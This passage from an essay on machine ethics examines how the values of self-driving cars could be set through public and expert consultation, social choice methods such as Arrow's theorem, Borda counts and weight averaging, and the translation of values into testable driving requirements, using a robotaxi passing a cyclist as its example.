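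One hundred people then considered pairs of traffic scenarios. Each pair had a version with a high risk of harm, such as an empty car's brakes failing as a cashier and a lawyer crossed in front of it, and a version with a low risk, as in everyday driving. Participants scored the relevance of each consideration from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), explained their answers, and could add their own considerations. The table gives the average scores for seven of the ten considerations.

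| Consideration | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

When lives were at stake, participants largely set aside the law and the cost of repairs, but both mattered much more to them in ordinary driving. A company that asked people only about rare dilemmas might conclude that they care little whether its cars obey traffic law, which would be wrong for almost every journey.

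The ordinary-driving column would also mislead a company that used the scores as weights. Damage to the car scored nearly as high as physical harm, but it is hard to believe that these participants would let a pedestrian be injured to avoid a dented door. More likely, they assumed that nobody would get hurt, so damage to the car seemed worth considering. Participants scoring relevance don't have to choose between values, since they can give everything a 5. Flipse and Puylaert's respondents had to take points from one value to give them to another, which forced them to set priorities, but even this method doesn't show how many seconds of delay a cyclist's safety is worth.

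The scores also depend on some of the researchers' choices. When several scenarios concerned the same consideration, Gros and colleagues kept the highest average, because they wanted to know whether the consideration was ever relevant. This gave considerations with several scenarios more chances of a high score. The researchers recruited the participants on campus for €10 each, and all were between 18 and 34, so the study does not show what children, parents of teenagers or pensioners think of fair innings.

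Participants' additions to the list may be the most useful result. Only about half thought the list completely covered a car's decisions. Others mentioned energy use and the surroundings, such as whether a crash would happen in a city or on an empty country road. Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency to the list, which have no equivalent in medical ethics. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not make this kind of correction.

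### Asking experts about the cyclist

Another group of researchers asked about nearly the same situation as the one in which the robotaxi's passenger missed his train. Suryana and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes the scenario in full. A passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed, but the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but the car can't legally cross the solid double yellow lines to reach it, and no legal place to overtake is in sight.

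For the published version of their study, *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (2026), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues invited 35 specialists in automated vehicles and interviewed 18 of them (12 from universities and 6 from industry). They first asked what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre, then showed them a video of the cyclist and asked for reasons for and against the options. They wanted to collect the human reasons that a car would have to respond to under the tracking condition.

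Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers to the general questions into 13 categories:

- rule compliance, social appropriateness, environmental impact and fairness
- efficiency, passengers' and society's acceptance, and adaptation to local culture
- safety, interaction with other road users, and comfort
- continuous monitoring of the road, handing control back to a driver, and not relying on that driver to stay alert

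The detail behind these labels is often more informative than the labels. One specialist observed that a Dutch cyclist usually rides on unless a pedestrian has clearly committed to crossing, whereas in California the same behaviour might seem improper or even immoral. This fits Dignum's point, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, that cultures share much the same values but rank them differently. A company therefore can't assume that the results of a consultation in Delft will hold in San Francisco. Another specialist worried that lanes reserved for automated cars would disadvantage people who can't afford to use them, a concern about how road space is allocated rather than about any manoeuvre.

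Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priority from the cyclist scenario. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. The law and the safety of the traffic system matter but can give way, and comfort or punctuality count only when safety does not suffer. A car could therefore cross the double lines if strict compliance would undermine something more important. Some specialists started from a different position. One said in the general part of the interview that a car should protect its occupants when the situation is uncertain, and another recommended following the traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear.

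No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, which suggests that Suryana and colleagues had found most of the reasons such specialists would give, though cyclists might give others. All but one of the specialists worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the paper presents the results as Western views. Some of the specialists presumably cycle, but the researchers chose them for their expertise, so the study included cyclists' interests only as described by people who study traffic.

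### What lay people know

Specialists should answer questions of fact, such as how likely a collision is when a car passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres, because a vote among residents cannot establish the answer. Most people do not know how often cameras misjudge a cyclist's position or how braking distance grows with speed, and a passing distance chosen without this knowledge could be dangerous.

But specialists also lack some of the relevant knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that the knowledge designers need to make a technology benefit society is spread across that society, and that neither engineers nor policymakers can be expected to have all of it. An engineer may know the car's error rate without knowing that cyclists on a particular road swing out to avoid a broken drain. A cyclist who rides there knows about the drain, and also knows how much room she needs to feel safe enough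 to keep riding. Specialists could give her the risk estimates and ask which trade-off she would accept.

Ziegfeld and colleagues designed workshops that combine the two kinds of knowledge. They intend the method for many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, but so far they have tried it on an app that advises people with chronic lung disease. In a two-hour session, three people from the researchers' own institute read short stories about the app, wrote down privately how it should behave, and then compared their answers. Writing first gave quieter people a chance to form their own views. Participants found it hard to name values and mostly told personal stories. The facilitator translated these into terms such as "autonomy" or "fairness" and, where possible, checked the terms with the participants.

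A second workshop dealt with what the values should mean in practice. The researchers had used the literature to break each value into measurable factors, such as pain and stress for patient well-being. A pharmacist, a children's nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who has the disease chose the three factors that mattered most. For each factor, they placed coloured chips on a five-point scale to mark when the app could acceptably recommend home care, medication or a call to a health professional. They then discussed how the factors affected one another and what would count as an exception.

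The researchers' list, drawn from a literature search, included pain but not shortness of breath. The participants had direct experience of the disease and noticed the omission immediately. They wrote shortness of breath on a blank card and put it among their top three, because it is more typical of this disease than pain. The participants were health professionals, though one was also a patient, so this does not show that lay people would do equally well.

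For the robotaxi, cyclists and drivers could place chips for "stay behind" and "overtake" along scales for wind, road width and the cyclist's age. The organisers would have to choose the participants carefully. The three health workers agreed that the most cautious recommendation should be followed whenever factors supported different ones, and that a shortage of staff should not limit a patient's care. A hospital manager might have objected to both rules. In a car, the first rule would mean staying behind the cyclist whenever any one factor favoured it, and a group without passengers might adopt it just as easily.

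### Accepted and acceptable

Social acceptance is an observable fact about what people tolerate or support, whereas moral acceptability is an ethical judgement. A city where most adults drive might accept cars that leave cyclists 0.8 metres of space, but a cyclist could be right that this is morally unacceptable even if she were heavily outvoted. Conversely, drivers may hate a policy of waiting behind children on bicycles even though it is justified.

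*Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation* (Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven, 2018) presents an online consultation method based on this distinction. Anyone with an account on the prototype platform can propose a question, which goes to debate if enough people support it within four weeks. Participants then suggest answers and argue for and against them, citing sources for factual claims. They vote on the five most popular answers to measure social acceptance. To measure moral acceptability, they also rate whether each answer would, for example, cause someone emotional suffering, treat people differently or deny anyone's rights. The platform publishes both results, so a council could see that a popular proposal had scored badly on fairness.

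The rating improves on a simple vote because people have to think about harm and unfairness separately from what they want. But the platform calculates its moral score by averaging participants' answers, so the score, like a vote, only measures what participants believe. If most drivers sincerely think that a close pass harms nobody, the 0.8-metre rule will score well on moral acceptability, and the cyclist will be outvoted on morality as well as preference. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists designed the original questionnaire to describe people's personal moral views, not to judge policies, and that their own adaptation of it still needs validation.

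They also describe an alternative for smaller groups, in which people discuss the values behind each option instead of filling in a questionnaire. They tried this in July 2017 at a citizens' event in Rotterdam with 616 active participants. The topics were education, identity, radicalisation, social media and cooperation, not vehicles. Participants ranked the possible answers to an issue, explained to each other which values were at stake and what those values meant to them, and then ranked the answers again.

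Half of the participants changed their ranking, and the group's first choice changed on 15 of the 65 issues. Most of the 303 people who completed a questionnaire afterwards said they understood the others better, including about 60% of those who had not changed their minds. The study had no comparison group that ranked the answers twice without a discussion, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. A change of mind also does not show that the new ranking is morally better, because a persuasive speaker could have moved people in the wrong direction.

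A discussion like this gives a company reasons it can examine, which a vote would not. If a cyclist explains that she needs room to swerve round potholes, the company can check the road to see whether she is right. The number of people who share her reason doesn't affect how good it is. Someone still has to judge how strong the reasons are and defend that judgement, so consultation can provide evidence for a moral argument but can't replace it.

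### Government dialogues and the danger of show

Governments have also organised discussions specifically about self-driving vehicles. In 2018 and 2019, Britain's Department for Transport held workshops with about 150 members of the public in five places. Participants heard from specialists before setting conditions for accepting the technology. They wanted proof that the vehicles were safe and secure, fair access to them, clear accountability when something went wrong, and continued control over their choice of transport. *The Great Self-Driving Exploration*, published by the department in 2023, describes a later project in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, where people discussed self-driving vehicles and rode in them.

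These participants were more representative of the public than Gros and colleagues' students or Suryana and colleagues' specialists, and they had time to learn and reconsider. Like the specialists, they talked mostly about everyday matters and not about whom a car should kill. But conditions such as "proven safe" are so general that almost any company could endorse them. Participants also learned from a ride only how the car feels to a passenger. A fair programme would also have had the car overtake willing participants on bicycles on a closed track.

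Any organiser can hold such events for show. A 2020 European Commission expert report made inclusive deliberation one of its eight ethical principles for automated vehicles. A company could comply with the wording of that principle by consulting a few cyclists after its engineers had fixed how much room its vehicles leave when passing them. In discussing the report, Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall a notorious example from road building, in which officials asked citizens for the best route for a new road but never asked whether they needed the road. They want stakeholders to have enough power to influence which forms of automation a society develops, for whom, and occasionally whether it needs any.

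### From consulted to open

The cyclist could attend that afternoon and truthfully say the company had consulted her. The process would have to pass four more tests to be open as well.

**Access** means that people affected by the cars can take part without being customers or waiting for an invitation. A public web page isn't enough, because a blind resident may need a version that works with a screen reader, and a school may need someone to visit. Under the framework that Gros and colleagues use, a governing body appoints the people whose views will shape the car's values. That could produce a well-balanced group, but outsiders would need to know how the body chose it.

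**Published questions and results.** Anyone can see what the organisers asked, who answered and what they said. This matters a great deal because of how much depends on the wording. For the cyclist video, Suryana and colleagues first asked what everyone on the road would do next, rather than what they should do. Readers can tell because the researchers published their questions. The company should likewise reveal whether it asked cyclists "How much room do you need?" or "Is 1.2 metres enough?"

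**Reasons for rejecting input.** The organisers say which suggestions they rejected and why. Participants in Gros and colleagues' study gave arrival time low scores because they thought safety should come first, but the researchers argue that it must stay in the sum, since a car that ignored time would have no advantage over walking. Participants can dispute that argument because it is published. The company need not accept every request, and Flipse and Puylaert reasonably say that a dialogue should inform designers without letting other groups hijack their work.

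**A way to reopen the decision.** People can have a decision reconsidered when circumstances change or they produce new evidence. Robotaxi companies update their software often, and the residents of a street change too. The company could agree in advance to review the passing distance after a certain number of complaints, a serious injury or a major change to its planner. Verdiesen and colleagues' platform goes further by letting participants propose the question themselves, so they could ask whether robotaxis should use the school road at all.

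A process could pass all four tests and still produce a bad rule, for the same reason that a popular rule can be morally unacceptable. But the cyclist could see where the mistake came from and would have some way to get it corrected.

### The British safety principles

These tests apply to a consultation now under way in Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself and to monitor how such vehicles perform. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

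While preparing the statement, the minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, but can choose which ones. The Department for Transport also published a call for evidence, open to everyone from 10 June to 1 September 2025, on the safety standard, the content of the principles and how to use them. No statement was in force at the end of 2025. The government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, after more consultation.

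The call for evidence was more open than the law required, since the cyclist could have replied without belonging to any organisation. But she may not have heard of it. Written consultations on technical regulation tend to attract companies and campaign groups with staff to answer them, and few children reply. The earlier public workshops could partly make up for this if officials used the findings when drafting the principles and explained how.

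The department published its questions, but whether it meets the tests of results and reasons depends on what it releases with the draft. The cyclist could learn what others had said from a summary of the replies. If she and many others had asked for a minimum passing distance and the department left it out of the draft, it would also need to explain why. It might have a good reason, since drivers should already leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 miles an hour under the Highway Code, and a statement of general principles may be the wrong place for such a number. But a company would then have to decide what its cars should do when there isn't room to leave 1.5 metres, and the consultation would not have covered that decision, which is the one that affects her most.

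Parliament had also chosen a human driver as the standard before the department asked for views. People could comment on what "careful and competent" should mean, but not on whether a human driver was the right standard. This is less troubling than the road-building case, because elected legislators debated the Act in public. Still, cyclists sometimes have reason to fear even careful and competent drivers, and some might have asked for a machine to meet a higher standard.

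The Act requires the government to monitor self-driving vehicles against the principles and report on their performance every year, which could reveal that the vehicles are falling short. If the cyclist thinks the principles themselves are wrong, she can write to her member of Parliament or respond to the next consultation, but the Act gives her no procedure for making the government reconsider them.

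## Settling conflicts between stakeholders' values

An open consultation can still leave the company without an answer. Suppose the company asks people whether its cars should stay behind the cyclist on the road with the solid line, pass her closely within the lane, or cross the line to pass her with more room. Everyone accepts the planner's scores for risk, delay and line crossing, but the replies fall into three groups of equal size.

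| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk first | Stay | Wide | Close |
| Delay first, then risk | Wide | Close | Stay |
| Line first, then delay | Close | Stay | Wide |

The company puts the options to a vote, two at a time. Staying behind beats passing wide because the risk-first and line-first groups prefer it. Passing wide beats passing close because the risk-first and delay-first groups prefer it. But passing close beats staying behind because the delay-first and line-first groups would rather not wait. Whichever option the company chooses, two thirds of the people it asked would prefer another.

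If the company holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between staying behind and passing wide, the close pass wins the second, even though it is the most dangerous of the three. A company that wanted short journeys could choose that order and get the close pass without miscounting any votes.

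### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With more than two options, no procedure for combining people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet all five of the conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The procedure must accept any rankings people might have. It must always produce a ranking, never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. There can be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

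The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings and uses no other information. Many actual sets of rankings cause no trouble, and a company can collect more than rankings. So people who follow the political scientist William Riker in taking the theorem to mean that government by the will of the people is an illusion go too far.

It could also ask a simpler question, such as how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist. Each person probably has a favourite distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the median of their favourite distances. This doesn't work for the three manoeuvres, because each is some group's last choice. If people judged the manoeuvres along a single scale,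 the middle one would be nobody's last choice.

The median also doesn't reflect how far the other voters' preferences are from it. If 60% of people want a gap of one metre and 40% want two, the median is one metre, and it would still be one metre if the 40% wanted five.

Another option is to relax Arrow's independence condition, which Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls unjustifiably strong. One method that violates this condition is the Borda count. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, and the option with the most points wins. For the three equal groups, however, the options tie. They would tie under any method that treats all people alike and all options alike, because each option comes first, second and last equally often.

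The Borda count can pick a winner when the groups differ in size, but people can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 put risk first, 35 put delay first and 25 put the line first. Passing wide wins with 110 points, against 105 for staying behind and 85 for passing close. If ten of the risk-first people pretend that passing wide is their last choice, passing wide drops to 100 points and staying behind wins. If all 40 do the same, passing close wins with 125 points, the result they wanted least.

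### Averaging what people care about

Rankings also leave out how much people care about each consideration. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to estimate this from the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected about 18 million choices between pairs of outcomes from 1.3 million visitors, or roughly 14 choices each.
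2. For each visitor, they estimated weights for 23 features of an outcome, including the number of victims, whether they were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. The weighted features add up to a score. The model assumes some randomness in people's choices, so a visitor is equally likely to choose either of two outcomes with the same score, and has an 84% chance of choosing one that scores a point higher.
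3. They averaged each weight over all the visitors. They did this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. The car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the best. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

Averaging the groups' preferences into one model avoids cycles because each outcome gets a single number. There is also a proof that, given the averaged model, many common voting rules would accept the same winner, so nobody has to choose between the rules. But the averaged model no longer represents the separate groups whose disagreement caused the cycle.

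In tests, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two options and 95.1% of choices among ten. These results show that averaging loses little, but the tests did not measure whether the individual models were accurate. In a simulation with artificial voters, models trained on 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, but real visitors had made about half that many choices.

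The company could use the same method to decide about the cyclist. In the table, the weights are penalties, so the option with the lowest total is best. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the three groups' rankings.

| Group | Weights on risk, delay, line | Stay | Wide | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk first | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Delay first | 2, 3, 0 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Line first | 0, 3, 21 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
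| Average | 2, 2, 7 | 14 | 11 | 16 |

Passing wide wins. If the line-first group's weight on the line were 33 instead of 21, its ranking would not change, but the average for passing wide would rise to 15 and staying behind would win. The result depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, which Arrow thought made no sense. Noothigattu and colleagues' model makes this comparison in an odd way. It assumes the same randomness in everyone's choices, so people who choose consistently get larger weights, and more influence on the average, than people who waver because they see both sides.

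In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual methods for training language models on human feedback. These methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy evidence of one shared truth, and they settle trade-offs between values without revealing how. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise expect much of the noise in visitors' answers to cancel out. That is reasonable for careless clicks, but the line-first and delay-first groups disagree because they hold different values, not because either group made a mistake.

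Averaging can also give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. The more often the groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputed cases decided the minority's way. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and everyone answers honestly. If the groups disagree about half of all cases, the minority's preference prevails in about 26% of the disputed ones. If they disagree about five sixths of all cases, it prevails in about 13%.

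Things get worse if people exaggerate, because the majority can always adjust its answers to cancel out the minority's. In any stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform than this, and few people would know enough about everyone else's answers to exaggerate so precisely. One person may also be able to manipulate an online poll simply by voting several times, a danger that *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) mentions.

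Taking the median of each weight makes exaggeration less useful. In the table, the medians are 2 for risk, 3 for delay and 0 for the line, which are the delay-first group's weights. The line no longer counts, however much the line-first group cares about it. Feffer and colleagues found that in their two-group model this method always gives the majority its way. A related method picks the set of weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's, but people can sometimes gain by misreporting their weights with this method too.

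The company could instead pick one person at random and use their weights. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and a minority of 30% would get its way in 30% of disputes on average. But Feffer and colleagues cite economists who thought this left too much to chance. In the cyclist's case, the chance of the close pass would be one in three.

### Arguing over the weights

In multi-criteria analysis, stakeholders agree on the options and criteria, score each option, propose and discuss weights, and check how much the result changes when the weights do. This can show that some disagreements don't affect the decision. With the planner's original weights on risk and delay, for example, the car stays behind the cyclist whether the weight on the line is 3 or 30, so stakeholders don't need to agree on which of those values to use.

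But the view that no delay could ever justify crossing the line has to be represented by a ranking of rules rather than a weight. Adding an option can also make the ranking of options unstable. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes that some procedures for ranking AI models on several measures at once have this problem when the set of models changes.

Software can also choose the rules. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) start with ratings, from −1 to 1, of how praiseworthy each value makes performing an action or refraining from it. A rule that requires an action promotes a value if, according to that value, performing the action is good and skipping it is bad. The software looks for the set of rules that best promotes the values and contains no redundant or conflicting rules. But the decision-maker supplies both the values and the candidate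 rules, so the software can't select a rule about waiting behind children, for example, unless someone at the company proposes one.

### Changing people's minds, or the road

All these methods take people's views as fixed, but discussion can change them. In reflective equilibrium, a method that Rawls made famous, people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until they fit together. The line-first group would have to consider whether it accepts a ranking that puts the close pass first. If its members care about the line because it prevents collisions, they may decide that it makes little sense to risk hitting a cyclist to avoid crossing it. If they keep the line first but put risk ahead of delay, their ranking becomes stay, close, wide, and staying behind beats each of the other options by two groups to one.

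There is some evidence that discussion has this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Christian List and colleagues in which deliberation sometimes gave people's preferences more of the structure that prevents cycles. But deliberation doesn't guarantee this. The delay-first group could reflect just as carefully and still think a small risk is worth taking to save several minutes, and a coherent set of views can be wrong.

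Stakeholders can also change the options. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) blame society for forcing Jean Valjean, in *Les Misérables*, to choose between stealing bread and letting his sister's family starve. For driverless vehicles, they imagine owners, passengers, the public, road authorities, insurers, manufacturers and regulators working out what each owes the others. Road authorities might promise up-to-date information about road conditions, for example, and regulators might promise to investigate incidents.

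In the cyclist example, the law could let cars cross a solid line to pass a slow bicycle when the road is clear, as British law does for bicycles travelling at up to 10 miles an hour. Passing wide would then break no rule, so the line-first group would have no reason to rank it last. The delay-first and line-first groups would prefer it to staying behind, and the risk-first and delay-first groups would prefer it to passing close, so it would win both votes. Two sensible discussions could therefore end with different manoeuvres. Passing wide also puts some risk on oncoming drivers, who would need a say in the decision.

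### Rights, majorities and experts

If people still disagree, a government can delegate the question to a body that has to give reasons for its answer. Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which published its rules in 2017. The rules forbid a car from choosing between victims by characteristics such as age or sex. In 2021, Germany added a similar rule to its road traffic law, which bars a car's software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering somebody.

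This rule overrides the strong preference of the Moral Machine's visitors for sparing the young. It would also exclude many of the features in Noothigattu and colleagues' model, such as its separate counts of pregnant women, male athletes and female doctors. They admit that such features may be contentious. Holstein and colleagues argue that European and United Nations human rights law already forbids this kind of discrimination, and that the visitors' answers are therefore no basis for designing a car.

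The German rule does not settle the cyclist's case, since none of the manoeuvres involves choosing whose life to save. But a right can also help there by removing an option before the vote. If cyclists have a right to a minimum gap, passing close is ruled out, and staying behind beats passing wide by two groups to one. If an official instead removes only passing wide, because it is illegal, passing close beats staying behind by the same margin. The choice of which options to remove may therefore determine the result.

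The case for such rights is strong for people who are likely to be outvoted repeatedly. Cyclists are a minority on most roads, and they shouldn't have to win a vote to avoid being frightened or injured. Rights also have drawbacks, even for the people who hold them. The economist Amartya Sen proved that letting each person's preferences prevail within a personal domain can conflict with satisfying preferences that everyone shares.

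But somebody still has to choose the minimum gap. A commission's members may disagree about it as much as the public does, and voters can't remove them if they get it wrong. The members may also have more in common with each other than with the cyclist. If she can't trust a majority of drivers to protect her, she may have little reason to trust a panel chosen by a minister.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the obvious remedy of giving the public more of a say. The first of his five objections is that calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, rest on weak grounds. He would rely on existing political institutions instead. This has some appeal in the cyclist's case. A robotaxi company makes thousands of design choices, and if it consulted the public on each one, people with plenty of free time would have the most influence.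 Parliament and the road regulator already exist to act for everyone else.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common arguments against democratising AI, which they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that it may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too soon. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising" means. This matters here because Himmelreich objects to broad participation in many decisions, whereas a company can consult cyclists about passing distance without asking the public to vote on its braking software. Existing institutions also leave gaps, as Britain's consultation on safety principles did over narrow roads.

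Germany combined the reasoning of an expert commission with a vote by elected legislators, which seems better than relying on either alone. Anyone could challenge the commission's reasoning, and voters could hold legislators responsible for the law. Similarly, a panel that included cyclists could propose a minimum passing distance and publish its reasons, and an elected body could accept or reject the proposal. If accepted, the minimum would rule out the close pass before the company asked anyone to choose between waiting and crossing the line to pass.

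## Turning agreed values into driving requirements

Suppose a panel proposes that robotaxis leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space, and the elected body accepts. The engineer who has to program this still needs to know whether to measure from the side of the car or its mirrors, and to the cyclist's handlebars or elbow. She also needs to know whether the minimum applies when the cyclist has stopped at a red light, how certain the measurement must be, and what the car should do where there isn't room. The elected body voted only on the number, but these details could matter as much to the cyclist.

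### Reading the hierarchy in both directions

Dignum takes the hierarchy of values, norms and requirements from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. An engineer needs to know a lot about roads, bicycles and sensors to work down it from a value to a condition she can test. Working back up, she mostly has to keep asking what each requirement is for.

She can't deduce the lower layers from the upper ones. Nothing in the meaning of "safety" makes 1.5 metres right and 1.4 wrong, so at each step someone makes a choice that a reasonable person could have made differently. Between the safety of cyclists and what a car does on a narrow road, there are at least five such choices:

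1. Someone decides what "safety" means. Suppose the company takes it to mean that the car doesn't injure the cyclist.
2. Someone chooses the norm, which might be to leave her enough room to swerve. She needs more room to fall off sideways than to dodge a pothole, so it matters which of these the company has in mind.
3. Someone picks the number and says when it applies. The company might require 1.5 metres between the car's mirror and the cyclist's nearest point at up to 30 miles an hour, and more above that speed.
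4. Someone sets the margin for error. If the car's estimate of the gap is within 0.3 metres of the truth in 99 passes out of 100, it has to aim for 1.8 metres to be sure of leaving 1.5 that often. To succeed in 999 passes out of 1,000, it would have to aim wider still or have better sensors.
5. Someone decides what the car does when the gap isn't available. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb, and the car is two metres wide. Passing her takes 4.5 metres even without the margin for error, so the car has to stay behind or cross into the other lane.

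Together, these choices make up the operational interpretation of the cyclist's safety for this car on these roads. The last choice, which lets the car cross the line after two minutes, also serves another value by saving time for the passenger and the drivers queuing behind. If safety were the only concern, the car could stay behind her indefinitely. An engineer who traces the rule back to the values it serves will notice this, but a company could easily present it as one more safety rule.

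### If safety includes feeling safe

In slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes between conceptualising a value, which clarifies what it means in general, and specifying it for a particular context. The company conceptualised safety when it defined it as freedom from injury. A different definition would change the driving requirements derived from it.

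Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, use the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by cars that pass them lawfully but too closely. When researchers or developers ask what bothers them, the cyclists may mention splashing, noise and a blocked view as well as distance. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two readings of safety.

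| | Safety as not being injured | Safety as not being frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Leave room for a swerve | Don't crowd, startle or hurry her |
| When passing | At least 1.5 metres | At least 1.5 metres, 2 on a wet road, and no more than 20 km/h faster than she is riding |
| When there isn't room | Stay behind at a safe braking distance | Drop well back, and don't follow for more than a minute |
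| Evidence that it works | Records of crashes and near misses | What cyclists say |

The right-hand column is not simply a stricter version of the left. If safety means freedom from injury, staying behind the cyclist is the cautious course. But Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, cite a field test in which cyclists sped up and left less space beside them when a vehicle followed them for a long time, which they take as a sign of growing discomfort. A car that follows a cyclist for ten minutes may protect her from injury but frighten her the whole way. On a narrow road with a solid line, it may have no option that meets every requirement in the right-hand column.

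### Rules with exceptions

A bare minimum distance doesn't help an engineer with cases like this. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) propose a way to write rules that include their own exceptions, drawing on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The process has five stages. First, developers identify the relevant principles. Second, they match these principles to what the machine can do and write preliminary rules. Third, they look for concerns of each of the five kinds. Fourth, they find the conflicts between rules and resolve those they can. Finally, they refine the rules in a logic that allows new information to cancel an earlier conclusion.

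The process takes general principles, a list of the machine's capabilities and the views of stakeholders, and produces a set of rules with exceptions. For the cyclist, a preliminary rule might be to leave 1.5 metres when overtaking. Someone points out that some roads are too narrow, so the developers add "unless there isn't room, in which case stay behind". Someone else asks about ambulances, and they add "unless an emergency vehicle needs to get past, in which case pull over at the first safe place". Townsend and colleagues call considerations like these defeaters, because they remove or outweigh the reason for following the rule. Such a rule is limited because it covers only the exceptions somebody thought of.

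Townsend and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot that helps people get dressed, and they call it a proof of concept. They want empathy from the people who design the machine, not from the machine itself. This seems right for passing distances, since an engineer who has cycled along the road, unlike the car, can remember what a close pass feels like. They also deny that anyone can apply a principle mechanically. For example, working out what "enough room" means on a narrow road might persuade the company that it had the wrong idea of safety.

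### Checking from outside with a Glass Box

Rules are of little use to outsiders who can't tell whether a car follows them. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose checking an opaque system by its inputs and outputs alone. In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements on those inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, someone monitors the inputs and outputs, or tests the system in simulation, and reports which requirements it met.

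Because the interpretation is explicit, an inspector can check the same behaviour against several readings of a value. If a robotaxi leaves a 1.6-metre gap when passing the cyclist, but drives 40 km/h faster than her and goes through a puddle, it satisfies the left-hand column of the table and fails the right-hand one.

Aler Tubella and colleagues sketch the method without an experiment, but they illustrate it with a bank that wants its mortgage software to be fair. The bank might interpret fairness between bank and customer as never refusing someone whose payments would be under 30% of their income, which an inspector can check from one application. It might also want fairness between customers, so that people in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month get the same answer on similar loans. The inspector has to compare many applications to check that.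 A robotaxi company has the same two kinds of requirement. An inspector can check from one recorded pass whether the car left 1.5 metres, but needs many records to check whether the fleet treats all districts alike.

A badly chosen formula can also fail in unusual conditions. If the bank may charge no more than one and a half times the central bank's interest rate, it cannot charge any interest when that rate falls to zero. Similarly, a company might require a car to leave the cyclist five centimetres of room for each km/h of its speed. That gives 1.5 metres at 30 km/h but only 25 centimetres at 5 km/h, when the car is passing the cyclist in a traffic queue.

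### Limiting where a set of priorities applies

Carmakers already define a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions (such as road types, weather and speeds) in which they consider it safe to operate. Rakow and colleagues propose a Value-Aligned Operational Design Domain, which adds a ranking of goals. It also specifies which goals the car may trade off by itself, when it may start and must stop doing so, and who takes over.

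Their example is a car on a motorway that may choose for itself between cutting emissions, saving time and keeping traffic flowing, with no fixed order among these goals. The car can enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. Its owner has accepted journeys up to 20% longer, so the car asks the driver what to do if it is 85% confident that the delay will exceed this limit. It hands over control if it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds.

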